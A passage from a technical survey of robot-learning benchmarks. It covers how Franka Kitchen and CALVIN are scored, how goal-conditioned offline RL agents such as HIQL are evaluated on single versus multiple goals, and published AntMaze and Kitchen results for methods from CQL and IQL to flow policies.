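| At least one subtask complete | 100% | 50% |
| At least two | 100% | 50% |
| At least three | 0% | 50% |
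| All four | 0% | 50% |
| Mean number of subtasks | 2 | 2 |
| Normalised score | 50 | 50 |

The mean is the sum of the four shares, so it cannot show how they are distributed. If only a finished job is useful, B is clearly better. If the kitchen can be reset after a failure and the attempts are independent, B finishes the job within two attempts 75 per cent of the time, while A never finishes it. If each subtask is useful by itself, the two are equally productive and A is more predictable. To improve, A has to learn the second half of the task, while B, which can already do all of it, has to fail less often at the start.

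Real results show the same gap between average and success. On `mixed`, Sohal and colleagues compared their method with DPPO, an earlier way of improving a policy by trial and error. DPPO completed 3.00 subtasks on average but never all four. Their own method averaged 3.71 and completed all four in 69 per cent of episodes. On D4RL's scale, these averages are 75 and 93, which understates the difference in how often the methods finished the whole task. Both methods practise in the simulator, so neither is offline, but the scoring is the same.

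Gupta and colleagues reported both the average number of subtasks completed and the full success rate from the beginning. Across 17 sets of four subtasks, their two-level imitation policy completed an average of 2.4 subtasks, and an ordinary goal-conditioned policy trained on relabelled data completed 2.2. Their full success rates, 21.7 and 8.8 per cent, differed much more in relative terms.

A Kitchen score is therefore much more informative alongside the share of episodes that end with zero, one, two, three and four subtasks complete. Success rates for each subtask add further information, because a policy that always completes the same two subtasks has the same shares as one that completes a different pair each time. Results for each training run also help, because Policy B's figures could come from one unreliable policy or from averaging several runs, half of which learned the whole task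 and half of which learned nothing.

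## CALVIN: play data, instruction chains and two different uses

A Franka Kitchen policy has to complete the same four subtasks in every episode. In CALVIN (Composing Actions from Language and Vision), the series of tasks changes between episodes, and the robot arm receives an English instruction for each task. Mees, Hermann and colleagues (2022) designed the benchmark for policies that follow language, and most of the policies tested on it learn by imitation. Offline RL papers use the same simulator and recordings for a separate test with four fixed subtasks, a reward and no language. Papers call both tests CALVIN, although they measure different abilities.

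### The desk and the robot

The simulator runs on the PyBullet physics engine and contains a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper at a desk. The desk has a drawer, a sliding door, a switch for a light bulb, a button for a green LED and three coloured blocks. The scene has four versions, environments A, B, C and D, which differ in their textures and in the positions of the door, drawer, switch and button. The desk, the robot and the fixed camera stay in the same place.

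A policy can receive colour and depth images from the fixed camera and a second camera on the gripper, readings from a simulated touch sensor, and the arm's position. The simulator can also supply the exact positions of the objects. Mees and colleagues left these out of the language benchmark because a real robot would not have them, but the offline RL variant uses them.

The robot receives 30 actions a second. In the usual format, an action has seven numbers, which set the gripper's movement, its rotation and whether it opens or closes. The simulator computes the joint movements, so the policy has less to learn about the arm than in Franka Kitchen.

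### Play recordings with automatic labels

Three people controlled the arm through a virtual-reality headset for 24 hours, about six hours in each environment, and produced roughly 2.4 million steps. They had no training, knew nothing about the test tasks, and were told only to explore without dropping objects off the table. The resulting data is play in a more literal sense than the AntMaze or kitchen data.

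Software then attached instructions to parts of the recordings:

1. It picks a random window of 64 frames, about two seconds long.
2. A task detector compares the first and last frames to see whether the person completed one of 34 tasks in between.
3. The software rejects the window if the person completed any task in its first half, so that each example includes the approach to the object.
4. It attaches a sentence from a list of about 11 wordings for that task.

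People wrote the 389 sentences, but not by watching the recordings and describing them. The detector that labels the recordings also decides whether a policy has succeeded in the test, so the labels and the scoring rule use the same definition of each task.

Mees and colleagues say that 1 per cent of the data is labelled, and later papers repeat this figure. It probably compares the number of labelled windows, about 20,000, with the 2.4 million recorded steps. The labelled share of recording time could be far larger, because 20,000 windows of 64 frames contain 1.28 million frames, although some frames may appear in several windows. *CounterAlign* (2026) gives about 41,800 steps for each of the 34 tasks, a similar total of about 1.4 million. A method that trains only on labelled windows, as *Chain of World* (Yang, Di and colleagues, 2026) does, may therefore use a large part of the recordings.

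### Thirty-four tasks and three splits

Each task is a change in the scene between two moments, so the arm's route between them does not matter.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate a block left or right | 6 | It turns more than 60° about the vertical axis without tipping more than 30° |
| Push a block left or right | 6 | It moves more than 10 cm and rests on a surface before and after |
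| Lift a block from the table, drawer or sliding cabinet | 9 | It rises at least 5 cm, or 3 cm in the cabinet |
| Put a held block in the drawer or cabinet | 2 | The gripper holds the block at the start |
| Push a block into the drawer | 1 | The block starts on the table |
| Stack or unstack blocks | 2 | The gripper has let go of the stacked block at the end |
| Open or close the drawer | 2 | It moves at least 10 cm |
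| Move the sliding door left or right | 2 | It moves at least 12 cm |
| Turn the bulb or the LED on or off | 4 | The light changes |

The benchmark has three combinations of training and test environments, all of which test in D. In D→D, the policy trains only on recordings from D. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) reports that this dataset has 512,077 training steps and 99,022 validation steps, or about 5.7 hours in total. In ABCD→D, the policy trains on recordings from all four environments, so it has more data, which still includes the test scene. In ABC→D, it trains on recordings from A, B and C but none from D.

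ABC→D has become the usual test of generalisation, but its novelty is limited. The training data cover all the tasks with the same kinds of object, and the test adds new textures, new positions and new wordings of the instructions.

### Chains of five instructions

Mees and colleagues defined two tests. In the simpler one, the policy attempts each of the 34 tasks ten times, starting each attempt from the first state of a demonstration it has not seen.

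The main test has 1,000 chains of five instructions. In one, the robot has to open the drawer, push a block into it, pick the block up again, stack it on another and close the drawer. Mees and colleagues removed cyclic chains and impossible ones, such as those that required placing a block in a closed drawer. The arm starts each chain in a neutral pose. *MAST-VLA* (2026) gives the time limit as 360 steps, or 12 seconds, per instruction. When the policy completes an instruction, it receives the next one with the scene left as it is, and the chain ends at the first failure.

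The average chain length is the mean number of instructions completed before the first failure. *MAST-VLA* writes it as

average chain length = S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅,

where Sₖ is the share of chains in which the policy completes at least k instructions. A Kitchen score is a sum of the same kind, but Kitchen gives credit for subtasks in any order. In CALVIN, a policy that fails the first instruction scores 0 for that chain, even if it could have carried out the other four.

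### The first results

The baseline in the original paper was multi-context imitation learning (MCIL), an existing method that ignores reward. It cuts the play data into short windows and treats the last frame of each as the goal the person was pursuing. The policy learns to reproduce the person's actions given an image of that goal. In labelled windows, an instruction can replace the image. Because one policy learns from both, it can pick up most of its skills from unlabelled play.

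With colour images from the fixed camera only, MCIL had these results, in per cent except for the last column, which adds up the five chain results:

| Split | Single tasks | 1 in a row | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D→D | 53.9 | 48.9 | 12.9 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| ABCD→D | 35.6 | 28.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| ABC→D | 38.6 | 20.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

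In D→D, the policy completed the first instruction about half the time, and the second in only a quarter of those cases. In ABC→D, it completed both in one chain out of a hundred. The arm's starting position may be part of the reason. The single-task test starts with the arm where a person had it just before doing that task, which is a strong hint about what to do. Mees and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on this position. Chains start from a neutral pose, which removes the hint for the first instruction. For the second, the arm is wherever the first task left it, which may suggest the wrong task.

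Adding recordings from the other three environments halved the average chain length in environment D. Mees and colleagues suggest that pooling data from different scenes can widen the mismatch between the recorded behaviour and the learned policy. They also used the same training settings for all three splits, so settings that suited a single environment could explain some of the drop.

### From success rates to chain lengths

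Suppose that every instruction succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before. Then Sₖ = pᵏ, and the average chain length is p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵:

| Success rate per instruction | Chains with all five complete | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 2.69 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 3.69 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 4.30 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 4.71 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 4.85 |

Chain length magnifies differences between good policies. Raising the success rate from 0.90 to 0.95, an increase of about a twentieth, raises the chain length by a sixth. Near the top of the scale, small gains in length represent large cuts in failures. For example, a policy that improves from 4.71 to 4.85 has halved its failure rate.

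Real policies may not follow this formula, because the simulator does not reset the scene between instructions. In the chain with the drawer, a policy might push the block into a corner where the gripper can't reach it. The detector would count the push as a success, but the next instruction would then fail. The arm may also finish one task in a pose that makes the next one difficult.

Two recent sets of results have this pattern. *FluentAct* (2026) reports an average length of 4.52 on ABC→D, and *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) reports 4.509 for its own run of FLOWER, an existing policy. Dividing each Sₖ by the one before gives the success rate at each position, among chains that got that far:

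| Policy | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FluentAct* | 98.9% | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.5% | 93.8% |
| FLOWER, as run in *EmbodiedSkills* | 99.5% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 89.2% |

FLOWER succeeded on 95.2 per cent of the instructions it attempted. If success on each instruction were independent of the others, that rate would give an average length of 4.32. The actual figure is higher because FLOWER's failures came late in the chains, where a failure leaves fewer instructions unattempted.

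The decline may occur because earlier steps interfere with later ones, or because harder tasks tend to come later, since some tasks are possible only after others. Running the later instructions from clean starting scenes would separate the two explanations.

There is also an effect in the opposite direction, because the chains that reach the fifth instruction tend to be the easier ones. Pooling results from different policies strengthens this effect. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested ten general-purpose vision-language models on the same ten chains. Of the 100 attempts, 60 completed the first instruction, 40 the second, 25 the third, 18 the fourth and nine the fifth. Among attempts that reached the instruction, the success rate rose from 60 per cent on the first to 72 per cent on the fourth, probably because the stronger models made up more of the remaining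 attempts.

These effects can cancel out, so a good fit to the formula does not establish that the instructions are independent. The policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) had an average length of 3.625, with 3,625 successes in 4,054 attempted instructions (89.4 per cent). At that rate, the formula predicts an average length of 3.62 and 57.2 per cent of chains completed. The observed share was 57.1 per cent.

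Because the chain ends at the first failure, the score also doesn't show whether the policy could have recovered. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) added a system that diagnoses a failed instruction and lets the policy try again from the same scene. The average number of completed instructions rose for all three policies it tested, so some failures were recoverable. Scores with retries come from a different protocol, so they are not comparable with standard scores.

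### Scores close to five

The highest ABC→D score published in 2025 or 2026 appears to be 4.75, from *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026). The model completed all five instructions in 88.1 per cent of chains and failed about 2.4 per cent of the instructions it attempted, compared with 4.1 per cent for *FluentAct*. The best earlier score that *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* cites is 4.54. It also lists FLOWER at 4.53 and UniVLA at 4.41, both from 2025.

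Differences of a few hundredths in average length mean little at this level. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) repeated the ABC→D test with three evaluation seeds, and the average length varied by about 0.02 to 0.03. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* reports a much larger lead of 0.21.

The best model now scores almost as well when its training data leaves out the test environment. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* scored 4.80 on ABCD→D and 4.75 on ABC→D, which has no training data from D. Yang and colleagues' model dropped further, from 4.473 to 4.211. These scores don't measure robustness to larger changes in the scene.

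These models are trained on a great deal of data from outside CALVIN. Most are vision-language-action models, which start from a network trained on images and text and learn to output robot actions. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* starts from Qwen3-VL, a model with about 4 billion parameters. It was then pretrained on over 80 million image-and-text samples and about 200 million steps of robot recordings, more than 80 times the size of the whole CALVIN dataset. The recordings came from public datasets and from the company's own robots, which took apart Lego models and folded towels. Yang and colleagues started from Emu3, a model with 8.5 billion parameters, and adapted a video encoder using 237,000 robot videos.

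A strong starting model can matter more than the method under study. In *CounterAlign*, plain imitation starting from π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model, scored 3.93 on ABC→D, and the proposed method raised this to 4.03. *CounterAlign* attributes the small gain to CALVIN's large and varied dataset, which leaves less for a better training method to correct.

*ProgressVLA* (2026) gives more direct evidence about pretraining because it compares one system with and without it. The pretraining data came from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings. When the system used its guidance towards completing the task, pretraining raised the share of chains with all five instructions complete from 52.8 to 56.4 per cent. *ProgressVLA* describes the improvement without that guidance as large and consistent, especially on longer chains.

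The methods also use different sensors. *IGRD* (2026) reports a score of 4.02, the best among the methods it compares that use only the fixed camera and the instruction. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* also takes the arm's position as an input. To account for differences in outside data, *DreamFormer* (2026) separately groups methods whose visual networks learn only from CALVIN. Comparisons within that group are better evidence about a method than an overall ranking, which also reflects differences in sensors and pretraining.

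High scores on the language benchmark are also weak evidence about offline RL, because a policy can reach them by imitation. Mees and colleagues do note that reinforcement learning is allowed and that the task detector could supply a sparse reward. Each instruction also names only the next step of the long task, so the policy does not have to work out which skills lead to a distant goal, though it does have to perform familiar skills from unfamiliar starting points.

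### The offline RL variant

In the other use of CALVIN, the robot also has to work out the sequence of subtasks. *Skill-based Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lim and Lee, 2022) introduced this use, adapting the simulator to test SkiMo, a method that learns short skills from recordings and plans with them. The robot has to open the drawer, turn on the light bulb, move the sliding door left and turn on the LED, and it earns 1 point for each subtask it completes in that order. The policy observes 21 numbers, 15 for the arm and six for the objects, and no images.

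SkiMo learns its skills from the play data and then practises the four subtasks in the simulator, so it is not an offline method. *HIQL* (2023), a method for learning to reach goals from fixed data, uses the same dataset and subtasks without the practice. It specifies the goal as a complete state in which all four subtasks are done, and gives 25 points for each completed subtask, for a maximum of 100. It completed a little under two subtasks on average.

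| | Language benchmark | Offline RL variant |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Play from D, ABC or ABCD, partly labelled with instructions | Play from D, without instructions |
| Observation | Usually camera images | 21 numbers, or images in some papers |
| Task | Five instructions, given one at a time | The same four subtasks every time |
| Reward | None needed | 1 per subtask |
| Time limit | 360 steps per instruction | 360 steps for all four subtasks in Shi and colleagues' version |
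| Main score | Average chain length, out of 5 | Completed subtasks, out of 4 or multiplied by 25 |

Shi and colleagues report 1,239 trajectories in the dataset, while *HIQL* reports 1,204, each 499 steps long. The difference of 35 equals the number of continuous recordings in the official D→D data, which has 31 for training and four for validation. The counts are consistent with a dataset made by cutting each recording into 500-frame pieces, with one shorter piece left over per recording. If so, the variant also trains on the official validation recordings, which does no harm when testing is done in the simulator. Most trajectories would also stop at an arbitrary moment, so a learning algorithm should not treat their last frames as true endings.

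Complete demonstrations of the four subtasks are probably rare or absent. Shi and colleagues put the average probability of any particular transition between subtasks below 0.1 per cent, which is consistent with dividing 1 by the number of possible ordered pairs of tasks. If people had moved evenly among the 34 tasks, any particular task would have followed another about 3 per cent of the time, and the three required transitions would have followed the first subtask about once in every 36,000 times it was done. Real play is less even, so only a count of the recordings could show how many complete demonstrations there are.

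Papers may differ on whether the agent must complete the subtasks in order. Shi and colleagues reward only the correct order, whereas *HIQL* mentions a reward whenever the agent achieves a subtask. A policy that receives only the final state has no information about the order, so under the stricter rule it could turn on the LED first and earn nothing for it. Papers that use this variant therefore need to state which rule they applied.

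Other offline RL papers use CALVIN differently. *Latent Plans for Task-Agnostic Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave the policy an image of the desired result and tested individual tasks, with 50 attempts at each and a new goal image for every attempt. Its success rates therefore don't fit in either column of the table.

The four-subtask variant remains far from solved. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports a method that completed all four subtasks in 8 per cent of attempts when it could observe the objects' positions, and in 1 per cent when it had only images. The best earlier method in the comparison managed 3 per cent with object positions. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, which uses imitation, completes five instructions in 88 per cent of chains, but it has extensive pretraining, an instruction for each task and up to 1,800 steps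 for the five tasks. Jeon and Lee's policy learns from about six hours of play and has to work out how to complete the four subtasks without such instructions. Because of these differences, the gap between the two results does not show that imitation is better than offline RL.

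## How goal-conditioned agents are evaluated on these tasks

In *HIQL*'s version of the CALVIN test, the policy is goal-conditioned, meaning it receives a goal state as an extra input. Researchers train such policies to reach many goals, but on AntMaze, Kitchen and the four-subtask version of CALVIN they often test each policy on only one goal.

### Reaching any state from any other

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built for offline goal-conditioned RL, defines the aim of these methods as learning to reach any state in the dataset from any other in the fewest steps. *Actionable Models* (Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues) had earlier proposed a similar aim for robots, which was to learn to reach any goal state in a dataset without hand-written rewards.

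The policy π(a | s, g) chooses an action from the current state s and the goal g. For every g, it should maximise the expected value of

1[s₀ = g] + γ × 1[s₁ = g] + γ² × 1[s₂ = g] + ⋯,

where 1[s = g] is 1 if the two states are equal and 0 otherwise. Discounting favours early arrival. An Ant almost never hits a set of 29 continuous numbers exactly, so the precise version of this formula uses a probability density, and a practical test needs some tolerance. Most tests also record only whether the agent arrives before the time limit, so they don't measure the "fewest steps" part of the aim.

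### Relabelling

The dataset needs no rewards, because the algorithm can compute them from the recorded states. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed this technique for agents that learn by trial and error from sparse rewards. According to *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021), the algorithm draws a recorded transition, sometimes replaces the intended goal with one that the agent achieved, and recomputes the reward. This lets the agent learn how to reach a place from an attempt that was meant to reach somewhere else and failed.

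Suppose a robot heading for a goal G passes through four states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and never gets to G. The reward is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else, as in *HIQL*. With G as the goal, every reward is −1, and the trajectory contains no example of success. With s₃ as the goal, the rewards in the four states are −1, −1, −1 and 0. Without discounting, the value of s₀ is then −3, which is minus the number of steps to the goal. Using s₁ and s₂ as goals too gives these values:

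| Current state | Goal s₁ | Goal s₂ | Goal s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| s₁ | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| s₂ | – | 0 | −1 |

The three recorded actions provide six training examples, because the first action leads towards three later states, the second towards two and the third towards one. The dash means that the robot never went back from s₂ to s₁, so the data do not show how long that would take.

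A goal can be just part of a later state. *GCHR* (2025) writes the goals available at step t as φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊₁) and so on to the end of the trajectory, where φ extracts the goal from a state. For a maze, φ could keep only the robot's x-y position.

If every goal comes from later in the same trajectory, the value function is trained only on goals that the robot went on to reach. Stitching also requires goals that the robot did not reach in that trajectory. Suppose another trajectory goes from s₂ to a new state, u. With u as the goal, s₂ has a value of −1, and Bellman updates carry this back to s₀, which gets −3 even though no trajectory runs from s₀ to u. Park and colleagues train such value functions with 50 per cent of goals drawn from later in the trajectory, 30 per cent drawn at random from the whole dataset and 20 per cent set to the current state. For the policy, they usually got better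 results using only goals from the same trajectory. They were somewhat surprised that these policies could still reach goals that require stitching, since this depends on how the network generalises.

Relabelling supplies the rewards for training, so the agent does not learn from the rewards stored in the dataset. For example, the difference between the Kitchen rewards in D4RL and Minari matters to a goal-conditioned method only if the researcher uses those rewards for scoring.

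### What an evaluation has to specify

A goal-conditioned score depends on how many goals the test uses, how the researcher draws them, what the policy receives as its goal, and what counts as reaching it. These choices vary widely:

| Test | Goals | What the policy receives | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HIQL* on AntMaze | One per maze | A full state | Torso close to the target position |
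| *HIQL* on Kitchen and CALVIN | One per dataset | A full state with all four subtasks done | Each subtask |
| CALVIN's language benchmark | 1,000 chains of five | A sentence at a time | The task detector's conditions |
| *OGBench* AntMaze | Five per task | A full state | Ant close to the target position |

A full state contains details that the test does not use. In AntMaze it specifies the angle of every leg joint, but an Ant succeeds in any posture if it is close enough to the target. Training is stricter because the relabelled reward is 0 only when the whole state matches the goal. A method may therefore use part of its network's capacity on postures that have no effect on the score. Park and colleagues offer a variant that gives the policy only the relevant numbers, such as the x-y position, which could help show whether a method fails at interpreting the goal or at reaching it.

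An image can hide part of the goal. In *OGBench*'s manipulation tasks, the simulator makes the robot arm transparent so that it does not block the camera's view of the objects. An instruction such as "open the drawer" leaves most of the scene unspecified, so many final states satisfy it.

### HIQL on all three tasks

*HIQL*, short for Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning, is designed for distant goals, where a good action and a bad one differ so little in value that small errors in the value network can hide the difference. The method learns one value function V(s, g) and uses it to train two policies:

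1. The high-level policy chooses a subgoal, usually 25 steps ahead on these tasks. It imitates the states that recorded trajectories reached 25 steps later, with more weight on those that have a higher value for the final goal.
2. The low-level policy chooses an action. It imitates recorded actions, with more weight on those that lead to states with a higher value for the subgoal.

The value function is trained with a variant of implicit Q-learning that does not need the recorded actions. This variant penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which pulls the estimates towards the best outcomes in the data. The method is unbiased only if the environment's dynamics are deterministic, as they are in AntMaze.

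*HIQL* illustrates the benefit of subgoals with a robot that moves left or right along a line. The error in each value is random and proportional to the distance from the goal. If errors are typically 10 per cent and the goal is 100 steps away, the paper's formula gives a one-level policy a 44 per cent chance of stepping the wrong way. With subgoals 10 steps ahead, the chance is at most 16 per cent. The calculation assumes that errors at different states are independent, which, according to the paper, may not hold for a neural network. A network tends to make similar errors at neighbouring states, and these partly cancel when a policy compares those states, so a one-level policy may do better in practice than the formula predicts.

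At test time, the policy receives one constructed goal state per dataset. In AntMaze, it combines the target's x-y coordinates with 27 other numbers copied from the first observation in the dataset. In Kitchen and CALVIN, it combines the state of the objects when all four subtasks are complete with the state of the arm in the first observation. The benchmark's original reward determines the score.

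In Kitchen's `mixed` dataset, no demonstration completes all four subtasks, so relabelling never produces the test goal, and the policy has to generalise to it. The goal arrangement in CALVIN may well occur in the data even if nobody performed the four subtasks in sequence, because objects stay where people leave them during play.

*HIQL* compares its method with four other goal-conditioned methods. Two are forms of behavioural cloning, one of which has two levels. GC-IQL learns values but has only one policy level. GC-POR has two levels, but its subgoal is just the next state. The table gives average scores over eight seeds, with the standard deviation for the full method:

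| Dataset | Cloning | Two-level cloning | GC-IQL | GC-POR | HIQL with full-state subgoals | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze `medium-diverse` | 67.3 | 71.6 | 63.5 | 74.8 | 89.9 | 86.8 ± 4.6 |
| AntMaze `medium-play` | 71.9 | 66.3 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 87.0 | 84.1 ± 10.8 |
| AntMaze `large-diverse` | 20.2 | 63.9 | 50.7 | 49.0 | 87.3 | 88.2 ± 5.3 |
| AntMaze `large-play` | 23.1 | 64.7 | 56.5 | 63.2 | 81.2 | 86.1 ± 7.5 |
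| Kitchen `partial` | 38.5 | 32.0 | 39.2 | 18.4 | 46.3 | 65.0 ± 9.2 |
| Kitchen `mixed` | 46.7 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 27.9 | 36.8 | 67.7 ± 6.8 |
| CALVIN | 17.3 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 23.4 | 43.8 ± 39.5 |

The full method beats all four on every dataset, but it does not have the highest AntMaze score in every case. For the medium mazes, *HIQL* also quotes another paper's scores of 100.0 and 93.3 for Trajectory Transformer, an older method that models whole trajectories.

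In the large mazes, much of HIQL's gain over plain cloning comes from using a two-level policy. Two-level cloning learns no value function, but it scores about 64, which is higher than GC-IQL and much higher than plain cloning. That makes up about two-thirds of the difference between plain cloning and HIQL. A high score in these mazes is therefore only partly evidence that the value function helps.

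Splitting the policy into two levels does not improve behavioral cloning on Kitchen or CALVIN. HIQL's advantage on these tasks depends heavily on how it represents subgoals. Its high-level policy normally outputs a ten-number code, learned with the value function, rather than a complete state. When the subgoals are complete states, its score on Kitchen's `mixed` dataset drops from 67.7 to 36.8, below plain cloning.

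Because Kitchen and CALVIN give partial credit, these scores also do not show how often the policy reached the goal it was given. HIQL could have scored 67.7 on `mixed` without a single complete success. On CALVIN, the standard deviation is almost as large as the average, so the eight training runs must have differed greatly, and "about two subtasks" may not describe a typical run.

### One goal or five

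*OGBench* (Park et al.) reports that papers using D4RL's AntMaze and Kitchen often train a policy for many goals but test it only on the task's original goal. It lists four examples, including *HIQL*, which has the same first author. Testing on a single goal cannot show whether the policy learned to reach other goals.

It also makes goal-conditioned methods look more comparable with ordinary offline RL than they are. An ordinary AntMaze policy has to learn its destination from the rewards but trains only to reach that one, whereas a goal-conditioned policy is given the coordinates but has to learn to reach every other destination too. The same score on the same maze can therefore reflect success at different learning problems.

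In *OGBench*, each task has five fixed pairs of start and goal states. The simulator varies both slightly at random, and an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. The agent attempts each pair 50 times at each of the last three evaluations during training, and its score is the success rate over all 750 episodes. *OGBench* uses eight seeds for tasks without images, so a published score on one of those tasks covers 6,000 episodes.

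Park and colleagues argue that testing on one goal can lead to wrong conclusions about methods. They compare GCIQL, a goal-conditioned form of implicit Q-learning, with QRL, which learns the number of steps between states as a kind of distance. Unlike the GC-IQL in *HIQL*, GCIQL also learns a value for each action. On D4RL's `large-diverse` data with its single goal, GCIQL scored 64 and QRL 37. In a maze with the same layout, but with *OGBench*'s own data and five goals, GCIQL scored 34 and QRL 75.

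This comparison changes both the training data and the number of goals. The scores for each goal in the *OGBench* maze suggest that the data matter more than the number of goals in this case. CRL, the third method below, learns to distinguish states that follow an action in the data from randomly chosen states.

| Method | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
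| GCIQL | 21 | 25 | 80 | 19 | 26 | 34 |
| QRL | 71 | 77 | 94 | 64 | 67 | 75 |
| CRL | 91 | 62 | 91 | 85 | 85 | 83 |

QRL beats GCIQL by at least 14 points on each of the five goals, so averaging over goals does not explain the reversal. D4RL's start and goal may differ from all five start-goal pairs, but the different training data are a more likely cause.

The comparison between QRL and CRL supports the argument better, because the data and the trained policies stay the same. CRL is ahead on average, but testing on goal 2 alone would have put QRL 15 points ahead. The choice of goal matters even more on another *OGBench* dataset of short trajectories in the medium maze. There, goal-conditioned cloning beats GCIQL 70 to 17 on the first goal and loses 1 to 32 on the fourth.

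Replacing numerical states with camera images can also reverse a ranking. In the large maze, HIQL scores 91 to CRL's 83 with numerical states, but 53 to CRL's 84 when the observations and goals are images.

Five goals are still a small sample of "any state from any other", and a benchmark's average depends on which tasks it includes. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (Koirala and Fleming, 2025) follows the five-goal rule on 16 *OGBench* datasets, eight with the Ant and eight with a simple point that moves through the same mazes. Its method, which trains a single network to do the work of HIQL's two policies in one step, averaged 54.4 against HIQL's 50.9. That lead came entirely from the point datasets, where the new method averaged 54.9 against 40.3. HIQL was ahead or level on all eight Ant datasets, with an average of 61.6 against 54.0.

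## Published scores from 2020 to 2026 and their statistical error

The scores of ordinary offline RL methods on AntMaze and Kitchen have risen substantially since 2020. Some increases are many times larger than the random error in a score, while others are well within it.

### The first results

Fu and colleagues published the first scores with D4RL itself, comparing ten methods on the v0 data with three training runs each. Seven of the ten scored 0 on all four medium and large maze datasets. One of the seven, an online agent that practised in the simulator, scored 0 even in the U-shaped maze. BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the data, scored 8.0 on `medium-diverse`, and BCQ scored 6.7 and 2.2 on the two large datasets. Only conservative Q-learning (CQL) did much better, with 61.2 on `medium-play`, 53.7 on `medium-diverse`, 15.8 on `large-play` and 14.9 on `large-diverse`. The U-shaped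 maze was far easier, and cloning alone scored 65.0 on `umaze`.

On Kitchen's `complete`, `partial` and `mixed` datasets, cloning scored 33.8, 33.8 and 47.5, and CQL scored 43.8, 49.8 and 51.0. None of the other eight methods beat cloning on any of the three. Kumar and colleagues describe CQL's result as a success rate of over 40 per cent, but Kitchen gives partial credit, so a score of 43.8 means only that the policy completed an average of 1.75 of the four subtasks.

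The CQL scores in the two papers are identical to the decimal, although Fu and colleagues mention three training runs and Kumar and colleagues four. The papers share three authors, so the scores probably come from one experiment and do not confirm each other.

### CQL, IQL and ReBRAC

CQL lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions. Kumar and colleagues tested two versions, which differ in how they choose the actions to push down. The version with the high maze scores compares the recorded action's value with a "soft maximum" over all actions, log Σ exp Q(s, a), which depends mostly on the highest estimate. In the corridor from the first section, suppose that the estimates at B are 5 for the jump, 1 for moving right and 0.81 for moving left. About 97 per cent of the downward push then falls on the jump. The other version gives more weight to actions that the previous policy favoured.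 It scored only 4.6 on `medium-play`, where the first version scored 61.2, and between 2 and 6 on the other three harder datasets. The early success on AntMaze therefore came from one form of the penalty, not from conservative values in general.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the problem of unfamiliar actions by never estimating their values. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train it in three parts:

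1. V(s) learns from the Q-values of recorded actions, with a lopsided squared error. On AntMaze, an estimate that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.
2. Q(s, a) learns to match r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error.
3. The policy imitates recorded actions, with a weight of exp(β(Q − V)), where β is 10 on AntMaze.

The lopsided error pulls V(s) toward the values of the better actions in the data. Suppose one in ten recorded actions at a junction has value 1 and the other nine have value 0. An ordinary squared error would give the average, 0.1, whereas IQL's lopsided error gives 0.5. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as the error becomes more lopsided, the estimate approaches the value of the best recorded action.

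Kostrikov and colleagues reported a total of 378.0 for IQL over the six AntMaze v0 datasets, against 303.6 for CQL. Most of the gain came from the large mazes, where IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5. On `umaze-diverse`, it scored 21.8 points below CQL. The Kitchen totals were 159.8 for IQL, 144.6 for CQL and 154.5 for behavioral cloning. Kostrikov and colleagues concluded that Kitchen distinguishes less between methods and that most RL methods perform about as well as imitation learning there.

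*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduced ReBRAC in 2023. It combines TD3+BC with several changes from other recent methods. The networks have three hidden layers instead of two, and the value network normalises the numbers passing between its layers. On AntMaze, the discount factor is 0.999 instead of 0.99. ReBRAC also adds a second penalty, in the update of the value function:

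target = r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − β₂ × (squared distance between a′ and the recorded next action)].

In ReBRAC, a separate coefficient, β₁, sets the strength of the policy's imitation term. ReBRAC averaged 76.8 over the six AntMaze v2 datasets, using the last checkpoint from each of ten training runs. The ReBRAC paper's re-tuned version of IQL averaged 58.3 when evaluated the same way. ReBRAC's settings differ from dataset to dataset, so its scores also reflect the search for those settings, which comparisons have to account for.

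### Diffusion and flow policies

Most of these methods use a policy with a single preferred action in each state. That action can fall between two recorded actions, such as a left turn and a right turn at a junction. Diffusion and flow policies can represent both turns.

Koirala and Fleming explain how a flow policy does this. In training, it takes a recorded action a and a random vector z, picks a point on the straight line between them, and learns the direction from z to a at that point. To act, it draws a new random vector and follows the learned directions in small steps until it reaches an action. Some starting points lead to the left turn and others to the right. A diffusion policy works similarly, gradually removing noise from a random vector. This can take tens or hundreds of steps per action, so several recent methods train a network to produce the action in one step. Many of them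 still combine imitation with a preference for high Q-values, as TD3+BC does.

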